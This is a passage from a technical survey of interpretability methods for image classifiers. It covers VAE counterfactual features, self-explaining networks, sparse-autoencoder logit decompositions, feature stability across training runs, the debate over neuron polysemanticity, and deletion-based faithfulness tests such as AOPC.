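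Two small mathematical cases show how the terms interact. In the first, the classifier has a single straight boundary, and the best $\alpha$ moves images straight across it while $\beta$ moves them along it. In the second, the classifier outputs "yes" only when two quantities are both positive. With two features in $\alpha$ and a small $\lambda$, both features point the same way, along the diagonal that raises the two quantities together. A larger $\lambda$ turns the features away from each other, towards the individual quantities. A user who saw only the small-$\lambda$ result would see two nearly identical features and could easily conclude that the classifier uses one criterion.

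O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore choose the settings in stages. They first add features to $\beta$ until the VAE fits the data about as well as it can. Then they move features from $\beta$ to $\alpha$ one at a time, raising $\lambda$ each time until the fit recovers, and stop when the mutual information no longer grows. For a classifier of handwritten threes and eights, this procedure gave one feature in $\alpha$ and seven in $\beta$. Changing the feature in $\alpha$ turned threes into eights without altering the stroke's slant or thickness. Changing the features in $\beta$ altered the digit's style without changing the classifier's answer.

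In a second test, the classifier sorted T-shirts, dresses and coats. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues replaced one latent feature at a time with a random value. Accuracy fell considerably when the replaced feature was in $\alpha$ and hardly at all when it was in $\beta$. Since training had maximised the influence of $\alpha$, this mostly confirms that the training worked. As in the method of de Mijolla and colleagues, the classifier receives only decoded images, without the residual.

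*Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (Tran, Akimoto and colleagues, 2021) does not guarantee that people will recognise the features, and its appendix notes that the factors should not, in general, be expected to be semantically meaningful. Tran and colleagues found a feature without a clear meaning when they applied the method to a classifier for the letters A to F, using ten latent features, three of them meant to affect the output. Lowering the most influential feature turned one D into a B and another D into a C. It changed the bottom, middle and right strokes, so no simple name fits it.

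Tran and colleagues wanted explanations of the form "this is an E because it has these parts and lacks that one". Their VAE gives each part an on-off switch $\gamma_i$ and a number $\alpha_i$ for the part's appearance, and the decoder receives the product $\gamma_i\alpha_i$. For a bottom stroke, $\alpha_i$ sets the length, and turning off $\gamma_i$ removes the stroke. Separate numbers describe the slant and width of the whole letter. The method drops the assumption that the features in $\alpha$ are independent, because strokes tend to occur together (an E has both a middle and a bottom one). It estimates how often each combination of switches occurs in the data and uses those frequencies to compute the mutual information.

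The three switches it learned for the letters correspond to a bottom, a middle and a right stroke. An image is an E because it has a bottom stroke (without it, the image would be an F), a middle stroke (without it, a C) and no right stroke (with one, a B). This explanation is very easy to read, largely because of two extra penalties. One discourages switches that alter many pixels, and the other discourages switches that add and remove pixels at the same time. When Tran and colleagues left the penalties out in a test on digits, they got a switch that replaced a 4, 7 or 9 with a 1, which had a large effect on the classifier but didn't explain its decisions.

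The second penalty suits pale strokes on a black background, but removing a fox's ear from a photograph means filling in what was behind it, which darkens some pixels and brightens others. StylEx and latent shift, which researchers have tested with users, also alter latent codes to show how an image would have to change for the classifier's output to change.

### Classifiers built on autoencoder features

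Another option is to make the explanation part of the classifier. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a linear model, which is easy to read because its score is a sum of features times fixed weights. Their self-explaining neural network, or SENN, keeps the sum but replaces the features with learned concepts and lets the weights vary from image to image:

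$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

An encoder computes the concept values $h_i(x)$, and a second, usually larger network computes a separate set of weights $\theta_i(x)$ for each class. The explanation of a decision is the list of these values and weights. It needs no separate method for dividing the score among the concepts, because the classifier computes each class's score by adding the products $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$.

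This guarantee is worth little if the weights can vary freely. A network could set one concept to 1 for every image and let its weight do all the classifying. The explanation would be "concept 1 accounts for the whole score", which is correct and useless. SENN therefore adds a penalty:

$$\mathcal L_\theta=\bigl\lVert\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J_h(x)\bigr\rVert$$

Here $J_h$ records how fast each concept changes as each pixel changes. The penalty is small when the score responds to a slight change in the image just as it would if the weights were fixed. It rules out the constant concept, for which $J_h$ is zero, so the penalty could vanish only if the score never changed either. The full training objective is

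$$\mathcal L_y+\lambda\,\mathcal L_\theta+\xi\,\mathcal L_h$$

where $\mathcal L_y$ penalises wrong classifications and $\mathcal L_h$ is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder whose encoder is $h$. A sparsity penalty encourages the network to describe each image with few concepts.

On handwritten digits, the penalty on the weights reduced accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at its strongest setting. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show what a concept represents with the training images that activate it most. One concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, mostly in sevens. Another consisted largely of stylised twos, which makes it closer to a class than to a middle-level feature. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the concepts followed dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. In one case the network labelled a deer as a ship, and the explanation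 showed that a concept for blue backgrounds counted against "deer", which is a useful clue about the mistake. But these interpretations are Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's own, and they did not test the concepts with users.

The best later evidence on whether SENN concepts carry meaning is for digits. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) compares the relevance of five SENN concepts with that of human concepts across digit images. Three matched a human concept fairly well: vertical line (correlation 0.71), horizontal line (0.71) and loop (0.57). The other two matched none well, but they might still represent something people would recognise, since the comparison covered only a handful of human concepts.

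Results are weaker on images other than digits. *C-SENN* (2022) reports that concepts become harder to interpret in complex scenes, such as those a self-driving car encounters. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes concepts learned without labels as often abstract and hard to put into words. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) paired learned concepts with human labels to get the best overall match. They scored the pairs with F1, which combines how often a concept is right when active with the share of labelled images it catches, and equals 1 for a perfect match. SENN scored between 0.58 and 0.61 on two digit tasks, 0.52 on skin lesions, 0.44 on everyday objects and 0.41 on birds.

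The model that De Santis and colleagues propose did better on all five, with scores from 0.55 to 0.88. It describes each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number, so it can record a vehicle's colour and size as well as its presence. They also ran a study with 72 participants, but it compared their model with BotCL, not SENN. SENN had matched the human labels better than BotCL on every dataset, so the study provides little evidence of how well people would understand SENN's concepts.

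One reason for the difficulty may be the autoencoder's objective. A SENN concept is a single number that helps rebuild the entire picture, and *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), which introduced BotCL, notes that SENN's concepts cover the whole image instead of parts of it. In the paper's tests on synthetic images in which shapes appear at random places, BotCL's accuracy was 78.5% with a reconstruction objective and 99.8% with an objective that compares images with each other instead. A few numbers that record which shapes are present cannot also record where they are, so they cannot rebuild the image, and training for reconstruction works against training for classification. The two versions did about equally well on digits, which sit in the centre of the picture.

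*GlanceNets* (2022) argues that a classifier built on concepts is only as interpretable as the concepts are. It also describes concept leakage, in which a learned concept carries information about something other than what it appears to represent. For example, if line thickness also slightly affected the value of a "diagonal stroke" concept, the classifier could use that information while the explanation mentioned only the stroke. SENN can explain only its own decisions, so someone who wants to know why an existing classifier made a decision would have to replace it with a SENN, which could reach its decisions differently. The SENN may also be less accurate. On 200 bird species, *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* reports 64.2% accuracy for SENN and 73.1% for an ordinary classifier.

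### Splitting a score exactly

An SAE trained on activations leaves the classifier as it is. Many image classifiers end with a linear layer, which computes the logit for class $c$ from the last activations $a$ with a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$:

$$f_c=w_c\cdot a+b_c$$

Write $z_j$ for the value of feature $j$, $d_j$ for its atom, $b_{\text{dec}}$ for the decoder's constant and $e$ for the SAE's reconstruction error. Then

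$$a=\sum_j z_j d_j+b_{\text{dec}}+e$$

Substituting the second equation into the first divides the logit among the features:

$$f_c=\sum_j\underbrace{z_j\,(w_c\cdot d_j)}_{\text{feature }j}+\underbrace{w_c\cdot b_{\text{dec}}+b_c}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{w_c\cdot e}_{\text{error}}$$

Suppose two features are active for a photograph that the classifier labels "fox". Feature 1 has the value 3, and each unit of it raises the fox logit by 0.5, so it contributes 1.5. Feature 2 has the value 2, and each unit lowers the logit by 0.5, so it contributes −1.0. With a bias of 0.2 and an error of 0.3, the logit is

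$$1.5-1.0+0.2+0.3=1.0$$

The split also lets us predict that the logit would be −0.5 without feature 1 and 2.0 without feature 2.

The error term deserves as much attention as the features because it can change the label. If the classifier used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations, the fox logit would be 0.7. If the wolf logit were 0.8 in both cases, the label would change from fox to wolf. As with the residual of an image, this can happen even when the reconstruction is good, because a small error in the direction of $w_c$ can change the logit more than a large error at right angles to it.

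A feature's contribution to a single logit can also be misleading. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a feature that adds 1.5 to both the "fox" and "wolf" logits doesn't affect which of the two is more likely. To explain why the classifier chose fox over wolf, we need feature $j$'s contribution to the difference between their logits, which is $z_j\,(w_{\text{fox}}-w_{\text{wolf}})\cdot d_j$.

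The split follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any dictionary, even one made of random atoms. The error term contains whatever the atoms fail to rebuild. An exact split therefore shows that the shares are correct for the chosen features, but not that the network uses those features or that a person could recognise them.

### Why earlier layers allow only an approximate split

The network applies non-linear steps between an earlier layer and the logit, so the effect of one feature depends on the others. Suppose a later neuron outputs $\max(0,\,u+v-3)$, and two features supply $u=2$ and $v=2$, giving an output of 1. Removing either feature lowers the output to 0, so the removal method assigns each an effect of 1. These effects add up to 2, twice the actual output. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 2 for each feature, which wrongly predicts that removing one would lower the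 output by 2. The two methods always agree at a linear final layer. At an earlier layer, the effect of the SAE's error also depends on the features, so it is no longer a separate term in the logit.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, prove that for features of the last activations, four common importance measures all rank the features so that deleting them in that order lowers the class score as fast as possible. They also tested eight importance methods at successive depths of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and found that the estimates became more faithful towards the end of the network.

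Many networks average their activations over all positions in the image just before the final layer. Averaging is linear too, so a dictionary fitted before it also gives an exact split, with a share for each feature at each position. Further back, an exact split requires a different kind of network, such as FaCT, a classifier designed so that concept contributions can be traced faithfully from its intermediate layers.

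### Clustering and factorisation

Methods for finding concepts in a classifier's activations without labels existed before SAEs. ACE (automatic concept extraction) cuts photographs of one class into segments of several sizes and runs the segments through the classifier. It groups the resulting activations with the clustering algorithm k-means and treats the centre of each cluster as a concept. CRAFT instead analyses the activations with non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique the Naples group used on pixels. ACE ranks its concepts with TCAV, while CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output is due to each concept, including its interactions with the others.

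Fel and colleagues show that these methods and SAEs all solve versions of one problem. Put the activations for each image in a row of a matrix $A$, and look for codes $U$ and atoms $V$ that minimise

$$\lVert A-UV^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

which is the total squared reconstruction error. The methods differ in what they allow $U$ and $V$ to be. The table gives those constraints, with two measurements from the last activations of ResNet50, averaged over ten classes. Instability is how much the atoms change when the method runs on different subsets of the images, and lower is better for both measurements.

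| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | Each code uses exactly one atom | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Principal component analysis | Atoms are at right angles to each other | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Non-negative factorisation (CRAFT) | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| SAE | A network computes the codes, with few non-zero entries | Not measured | Not measured |

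The constraints affect what an explanation can include. K-means assigns each activation to one cluster, so it cannot describe an activation as part ear and part snow. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the activations vary most, so it may miss a dog's head if every picture in the class shows one. Non-negative factorisation allows several parts at once, and Fel and colleagues prefer it as a compromise. Their comparison gives no figures for SAEs, so it doesn't show whether an SAE would have been better.

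ACE and CRAFT also build a separate dictionary for each class, so they would represent "pointed ear" with one atom for foxes and another for wolves. An SAE trained on all classes can use one feature for both, which lets a user directly compare that feature's contributions to the fox and wolf logits.

Finding a concept in the activations does not show that the classifier uses it, whichever method supplies the atoms. Fel and colleagues note that grass in a photograph of a St Bernard may be necessary for rebuilding the activations but irrelevant to the classifier's answer. The concept's importance therefore has to be measured separately. For the class "lemon", they found that the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. It also explained why the classifier mistook an orange for a lemon. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the classifier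 was right only 40% of the time. Fel and colleagues named these concepts themselves after looking at example images.

A name may also cover only part of what a concept responds to. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* tested ACE on synthetic images where five known shapes determine the class. ACE scored 0.27 out of 1 with five concepts and 0.22 with fifteen on purity, the degree to which each concept covers a single shape. Plain k-means on the network's activations, without cutting the images into segments, scored 0.72 and 0.98. Clustering can evidently isolate shapes, so ACE's segments may be the problem. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that an SAE can also satisfy all its usual mathematical conditions without its features matching human concepts.

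### Linking features to classes during training

SAEs are normally trained without regard to classes, so anyone who wants to know which features belong to "fox" has to work it out afterwards. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains the SAE to learn these links itself, in a table $M$ with a row for each of 16,384 features and a column for each of 1,000 classes. Each entry is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the strength of a link. The average is fixed at 40 classes per feature, although one feature may be linked to a single class and another to several hundred.

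A class's score for an image is roughly the share of the image's active features that are linked to the class. If 8 features are active and 6 have full links to "fox", the score for fox is 0.75. Training raises the score of the correct class relative to the others while reducing the reconstruction error. It adjusts both the encoder and the table, so the features change to fit the classes.

This makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate. The main version of ClasSAE accounted for 93.4% of the variance in its input, compared with 97.3% for a similar SAE trained without classes. When Stępień and colleagues shuffled the class labels at random, the figure was 97.7%, so the loss in accuracy comes from the class information, not the extra machinery. But the links held up on new images. The table agreed closely with one computed separately from held-out data (a mean similarity of 0.82, compared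 with 0.41 for the similar SAE).

The gains in classification and editing are less clear. The main version of ClasSAE chose the correct class for 75.0% of images using only the active features and the table, and the best version did so for 79.9%. But an ordinary SAE, with a table computed after training, reached 76.0%. Stępień and colleagues also deleted the features linked to a class and measured whether this disrupted recognition of that class and spared the others. With 600 features deleted, the main version scored 0.51 and the best ordinary SAE 0.43. With only 20 deleted, the main version scored 0.08, while several ordinary SAEs scored above 0.4. Class information seems to be spread over many features in ClasSAE, which makes it harder to give a short explanation.

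ClasSAE also explains less about a classifier than its name suggests, because Stępień and colleagues trained it on the output of CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images to text, and used ImageNet's labels as the classes rather than a classifier's decisions. Their mathematical analysis shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the best table links a feature to a class when the feature is active sufficiently more often for that class than for images in general. If most foxes in ImageNet stand on snow, the table could link a snow feature to "fox" whether or not any classifier relies on snow. Training on a classifier's activations and predictions would bring the links closer to its decisions, but they would still record only which features occur together with a prediction. By contrast, for a linear final layer, $w_{\text{fox}}\cdot d_{\text{snow}}$ directly gives the effect of the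 snow feature on the fox logit.

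## What the training objectives guarantee, in theory and across repeated runs

An autoencoder is trained to rebuild its input from a code that meets some constraint, such as staying close to a bell curve or keeping most of its numbers at zero. Neither the rebuilding nor the constraint depends on whether people recognise the features, so any recognisable features are a by-product. Researchers have studied how far to expect such features, both with proofs and by training the same autoencoder several times.

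### How β limits the code

Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE in 2017. Training minimises the VAE objective given earlier, which is the reconstruction error plus β times the KL term, usually with β above 1. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary VAE. The standard bell curve in the KL term is called the prior.

If the cloud has centre $\mu_i$ and width $\sigma_i$ along feature $i$, that feature adds

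$$\tfrac12\bigl(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\bigr)$$

to the KL term. A feature with centre 0 and width 1 for every image costs nothing, but it also carries no information, because all images get the same cloud. A feature with centre 1 and width 0.5 costs about 0.8. Suppose it records hair texture and lowers the reconstruction error by 2. At β = 1 it is worth having. At β = 4 its cost rises to 3.3, and the VAE does better to record hair texture less precisely or drop it.

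When β is high, the code is most likely to keep properties that change many pixels, such as size and position. It tends to lose fine detail, which makes reconstructions blurrier and the residual larger. Although β limits how much information the code records, it does not determine how the code divides that information among its features.

### Why the axes can turn

Suppose a VAE has learned the two factors behind pictures of a single shape, and stores size in $s$ and horizontal position in $t$. Now turn the two axes by 45 degrees:

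$$u=\frac{s+t}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{s-t}{\sqrt2}$$

Raising $u$ makes the shape larger and moves it to the right, while raising $v$ makes it larger and moves it to the left. A new decoder can recover $s=(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $t=(u-v)/\sqrt2$ and then draw the same pictures as before, so the fit is identical. The KL term is also identical, since a symmetric bell curve has the same shape from every angle, so the total loss is the same for any β.

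The turned axes would also distort an explanation. A classifier with score $2s$ uses size and ignores position. In terms of the new features, its score is $\sqrt2\,u+\sqrt2\,v$. For a shape with $s=1$ and $t=1$, feature $u$ gets all 2 points and $v$ gets none. If the same shape moves to $t=-1$, $v$ gets all 2 points and $u$ gets none. The shares add up to the correct score both times, but the explanation changes with position, which has no effect on the classifier.

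In practice, most VAEs cannot turn their axes freely, because their encoders can stretch a cloud only along the axes. If an image determines size more precisely than position, the cloud is an ellipse, and turning the axes would require a tilted ellipse that the encoder cannot produce. Michal Rolínek and colleagues showed in 2019 that this restriction makes VAEs tend towards axes like those of principal component analysis. Whether those axes match size and position depends on the images.

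### The impossibility theorem and its replies

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Francesco Locatello and colleagues extended the rotation argument to any prior with a density in which two or more latent features are independent, not only bell curves. For every such prior, infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ give $f(h)$ the same distribution as $h$ while making every number in $f(h)$ depend on every number in $h$. The proof reshapes each feature into a bell curve, rotates the features, and reshapes the result back.

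A decoder that undoes $f$ then produces the same distribution of images as the original decoder, so images alone give no reason to prefer the disentangled code to the mixed one. The theorem applies when there are no labels and no restrictions on the decoder. It shows that an equally good mixed solution exists, but not that training will find it.

Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed, which fixes the starting weights, and settings such as β often affected the disentanglement scores more than the choice of method did. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. The scores measure agreement with factors that researchers built into the images, so experiments with users are needed to find out whether a high score helps people.

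The responses to the theorem all add information that it leaves out. Locatello and colleagues later found that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough to choose good models from a set of runs. Pairs of images can also help. If two pictures differ only in position, one number changes in an aligned code and two change in the 45-degree code, so a preference for few changes favours the aligned code. Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved in 2020 that an additional observed variable, such as a class or a time, can identify the features up to their order and simple rescaling, provided it affects them in sufficiently varied ways.

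Daniella Horan and colleagues showed in 2021 that labels are unnecessary if the factors are independent and do not follow bell curves, and if small changes in them produce proportionate changes in the image, equally in every direction. This is an exception to the pessimistic reading of the theorem, but the conditions are hard to check for photographs of foxes. The method recovers the factors that generated the data. For a synthetic shape, these are size and position by construction, but nobody knows what they are for a face, or whether people would recognise all of them.

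### Sparse codes and the linear representation hypothesis

Sparsity removes the freedom to rotate the code. Turning a code of $(3,0)$ by 45 degrees gives about $(2.1,\,2.1)$, which raises the sum that an SAE penalizes from 3 to 4.2. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved in 2015 that if data are sums of a few atoms, and the sample contains enough different combinations of them, any equally sparse and exact reconstruction must use the same atoms, apart from their order and scale. If activations are built that way, this guarantee is much better than a VAE's.

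Superposition is one account of how they might be. On this account, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space, with the directions nearly at right angles. As long as few features are active at once, they interfere with each other only slightly. The linear representation hypothesis adds that these directions match concepts people understand. Chiaburu and colleagues write the mathematical part as three conditions on a dictionary of $m$ atoms $d_k$, each of length 1, for activations of $p$ numbers:

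$$m\gg p,\qquad |d_k\cdot d_l|\le\delta\ \text{ for } k\ne l,\qquad \text{at most } K\ll m \text{ atoms active at once}$$

A dictionary can meet these conditions without matching human concepts. Suppose a human dictionary meets all three and has one atom $f$ for "fox" and another $s$ for "snow", but in the photo collection every fox stands on snow and snow appears nowhere else. Replacing the two atoms with a single one, $(f+s)/\sqrt2$, leaves reconstruction just as good. If $f$ and $s$ are at right angles, the penalty for a fox photograph falls from $1+1=2$ to about 1.4, so the merged atom gives a lower training loss. Its overlap with any other atom is at most about 1.4 times the old limit $\delta$, and the dictionary is only one atom shorter. Hillar and Sommer's theorem does not rule out this merger, because the collection lacks the combinations that would separate fox from snow.

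Near-orthogonality is particularly weak evidence that features are meaningful, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of the activations in Sharma's aircraft study, typically have a cosine of about 0.04. Even the closest pair among 8,192 such directions would have a cosine of only about 0.2.

The linear part of the hypothesis is also disputed, at least for language models. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that pushed a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each worked for one task but produced an unrelated behaviour when added together. If a vector's direction always stood for one concept and its length for that concept's intensity, neither result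 should occur. Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, so they prove that such directions exist but not how common they are in ordinary use. He sees no reason, though, to regard the directions from SAEs as more natural.

### Different seeds, different features

If training recovered a unique set of features, two runs that differed only in their random seeds should learn the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this on language models in 2025. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds for an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B. SAEs that penalise the sum of the code were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of the largest values, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations rather than the definitive list of what the model uses.

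This seems to conflict with the earlier claim in Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that learned features are "largely universal between different models". They could both be true if a core of common features recurs and the many rare ones do not. Anthropic also describes the number of features as adjustable, with a small dictionary giving a coarse view and a large one a finer view. That is convenient for users, but it means the analyst decides whether "fox" is one feature or twenty.

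Because SAE features can change with the training seed, two analysts could give a user different lists of features for the same fox photograph. If the classifier's final layer is linear, a logit can be split exactly using any dictionary, so an exact split is no reason to prefer either list.

Vision models have the problem too. Thomas Fel and another group of colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs trained on similar image data could produce sharply different dictionaries, and they proposed archetypal SAEs as a remedy. An archetypal SAE cannot put its atoms just anywhere. Each atom must be a weighted average of real activations:

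$$d_k=\sum_i w_{ki}\,a_i,\qquad w_{ki}\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_{ki}=1$$

A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages. Fel and colleagues report much more stable dictionaries, and the relaxed version rebuilt activations about as well as the best existing SAEs. Stability matters because people can hardly learn to use features that change with every run. But it does not make the features match human concepts. An average of activations from images of foxes on snow would still mix fox and snow in every run.

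In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs beat random baselines. On synthetic data with known features, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. On language model activations, the researchers fixed either the atoms or the features' activation patterns at random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on an automatic measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

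The comparison undermines the inference that, because a feature has a clear description, training must have found the direction the network uses. It does not show that random numbers are interpretable, because the baselines still learned something. With random atoms, for instance, an encoder can still learn to switch features on for recognisable inputs. The same numbers may not hold for image classifiers, but a study of vision SAEs that reports high interpretability without a random baseline is open to the same doubt.

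### Were the neurons tangled in the first place?

The usual argument for SAEs starts with polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to apparently unrelated things. In the best-known example, neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who helped make such examples famous, now thinks he misread them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the AI company Goodfire in October 2026, he argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for InceptionV1 and that people can study a network's own neurons directly.

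Polysemanticity can occur without superposition, though the two are easily confused. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists ways this can happen, including the rotation argument again. Features can be at right angles to each other, and no more numerous than the neurons, yet point in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Cammarata explains polysemanticity differently. He thinks neurons first respond to one pattern and then extend to related ones, which he calls recursive generalisation.

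Cammarata has two kinds of evidence from vision models, one of which is a reinterpretation of two famous examples. He says the first, neuron 4e:55, detects a V shape, which occurs in both cats' faces and car fronts. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), in *推翻一切！* (2026), adds that a fox's pointed face and a fireboat's jets of water also excite the neuron, while round things suppress it. Earlier pictures of what excites the neuron showed whiskers and fur, apparently because the training photographs contain so many animals. The second example was a car detector that seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata says that no later neuron uses that combination to detect a car, and Leiphone reports that the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera symmetrically.

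The other evidence comes from retraining. Cammarata originally found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he counts 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the small ones had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, instead of arbitrary mixtures. In a harsher test that Leiphone describes, he cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten were interpretable, and one detected curves and rings that had previously taken ten separate neurons.

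The retraining results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a network short of neurons always packs unrelated features together. But the ten-neuron test is not decisive, because its layer may be a poor place to look for superposition. Superposition helps when features are rarely active together, and curves appear in most photographs. The near-perfect score also came from improved networks. Cammarata says the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, although he can follow its least legible neurons as they expand to cover neighboring features. Someone who has to explain a classifier with such layers cannot replace it with a cleaner one.

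Other evidence from InceptionV1 favours SAEs. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that were missing from the set visible in single neurons. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. Cammarata might answer that a curve at an in-between angle is just a blend of neighbouring detectors. That would counter the claim that the network packs features together arbitrarily, but the SAE would still have given people a recognisable feature that no single neuron provided. Leiphone, by contrast, reports that the SAE features in his experiments responded several times more broadly than the neurons.

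The claim depends on what "legible" means. According to Leiphone, one of Cammarata's neurons starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and ends up at broccoli. Each step makes sense once traced, but a person who knew only the first four would probably not have predicted broccoli, and prediction is part of what understandability means. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the claim stretches "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Cammarata himself conceded that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

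Firmer numbers are available for language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. In November, Goodfire published a companion to the essay. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model distinguished passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Prediction is the right kind of test, but a machine made the predictions, and random text is easy to rule out.

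Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password cracker and one about the author of a Gospel, and adds "John" both times (the cracker is John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

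The replies mostly concern how far this extends. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 language models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each piece of text rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation with that many parts is too long for anyone to read, even if each one is clean. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used and wants the same tests run on gibberish and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

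Even if Goodfire is right about neurons, SAEs may still be needed elsewhere in a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the running sum that carries information between a transformer's layers, but not in its neurons. The individual numbers in CLIP's output, on which Stępień and colleagues trained ClasSAE, are not natural units either. CLIP compares an image with a text by the angle between their vectors. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every angle unchanged, so the comparison doesn't tie a concept to any one number.

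## Tests that remove or change features and watch the classifier

To test which features a classifier uses, researchers remove or change a feature and measure how the classifier's output changes. This is a more direct check than training objectives or repeated runs, which don't show which features the classifier uses. Researchers first did this with pixels and image regions, and they now do it with SAE features inside the network.

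### Deleting regions in order of relevance

A deletion test starts from an explanation's ranking of the units. A program replaces the most relevant region of a photograph with something uninformative, such as random noise, and records the classifier's score for the original class. It then replaces the second region as well, then the third, and so on. If the ranking is right, the score should fall steeply at the start. Bach and colleagues had tested pixel rankings in this way, and Wojciech Samek and colleagues extended the test to regions in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They summarise the fall in one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

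$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Bigl\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\bigr)\Bigr\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets mean an average over images.

Suppose a classifier gives "fox" a score of 0.9 for the original photograph, then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as three regions are removed one at a time. The drops from the original score are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so the AOPC, which is their average, is 0.425. An explanation that ranked the same regions in the opposite order might produce scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, for an AOPC of 0.275. Both sequences end with the same image, so only the order accounts for the difference. The sizes of the relevance scores don't affect AOPC except by determining that order.

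AOPC values from different papers are rarely comparable. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) leaves out step 0, where the drop is always zero, and divides by the number of replacements. The first fox example would then score 0.567. The paper also deletes regions starting with the least relevant and measures the gap between the two curves, since under a good ranking the score should stay high while only unimportant regions are missing.

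The score also depends on what replaces the removed regions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines AOPC with replacements drawn at random from a chosen distribution, so the same ranking can get a different score under a different distribution. An image of a fox covered in squares of noise is unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's confidence may drop because of the noise as well as the missing ear. Deleting the same regions in random order gives a baseline for this effect.

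### The Naples scores

Apicella and colleagues ran deletion tests on their framework in 2022, replacing what they deleted with random noise. They used 100 images from STL-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, and 50 of the Aberdeen faces.

| Explanation | AOPC, STL-10 | AOPC, Aberdeen |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Flat segments | 0.598 | 0.571 |
| Hierarchical segments | 0.732 | 0.661 |

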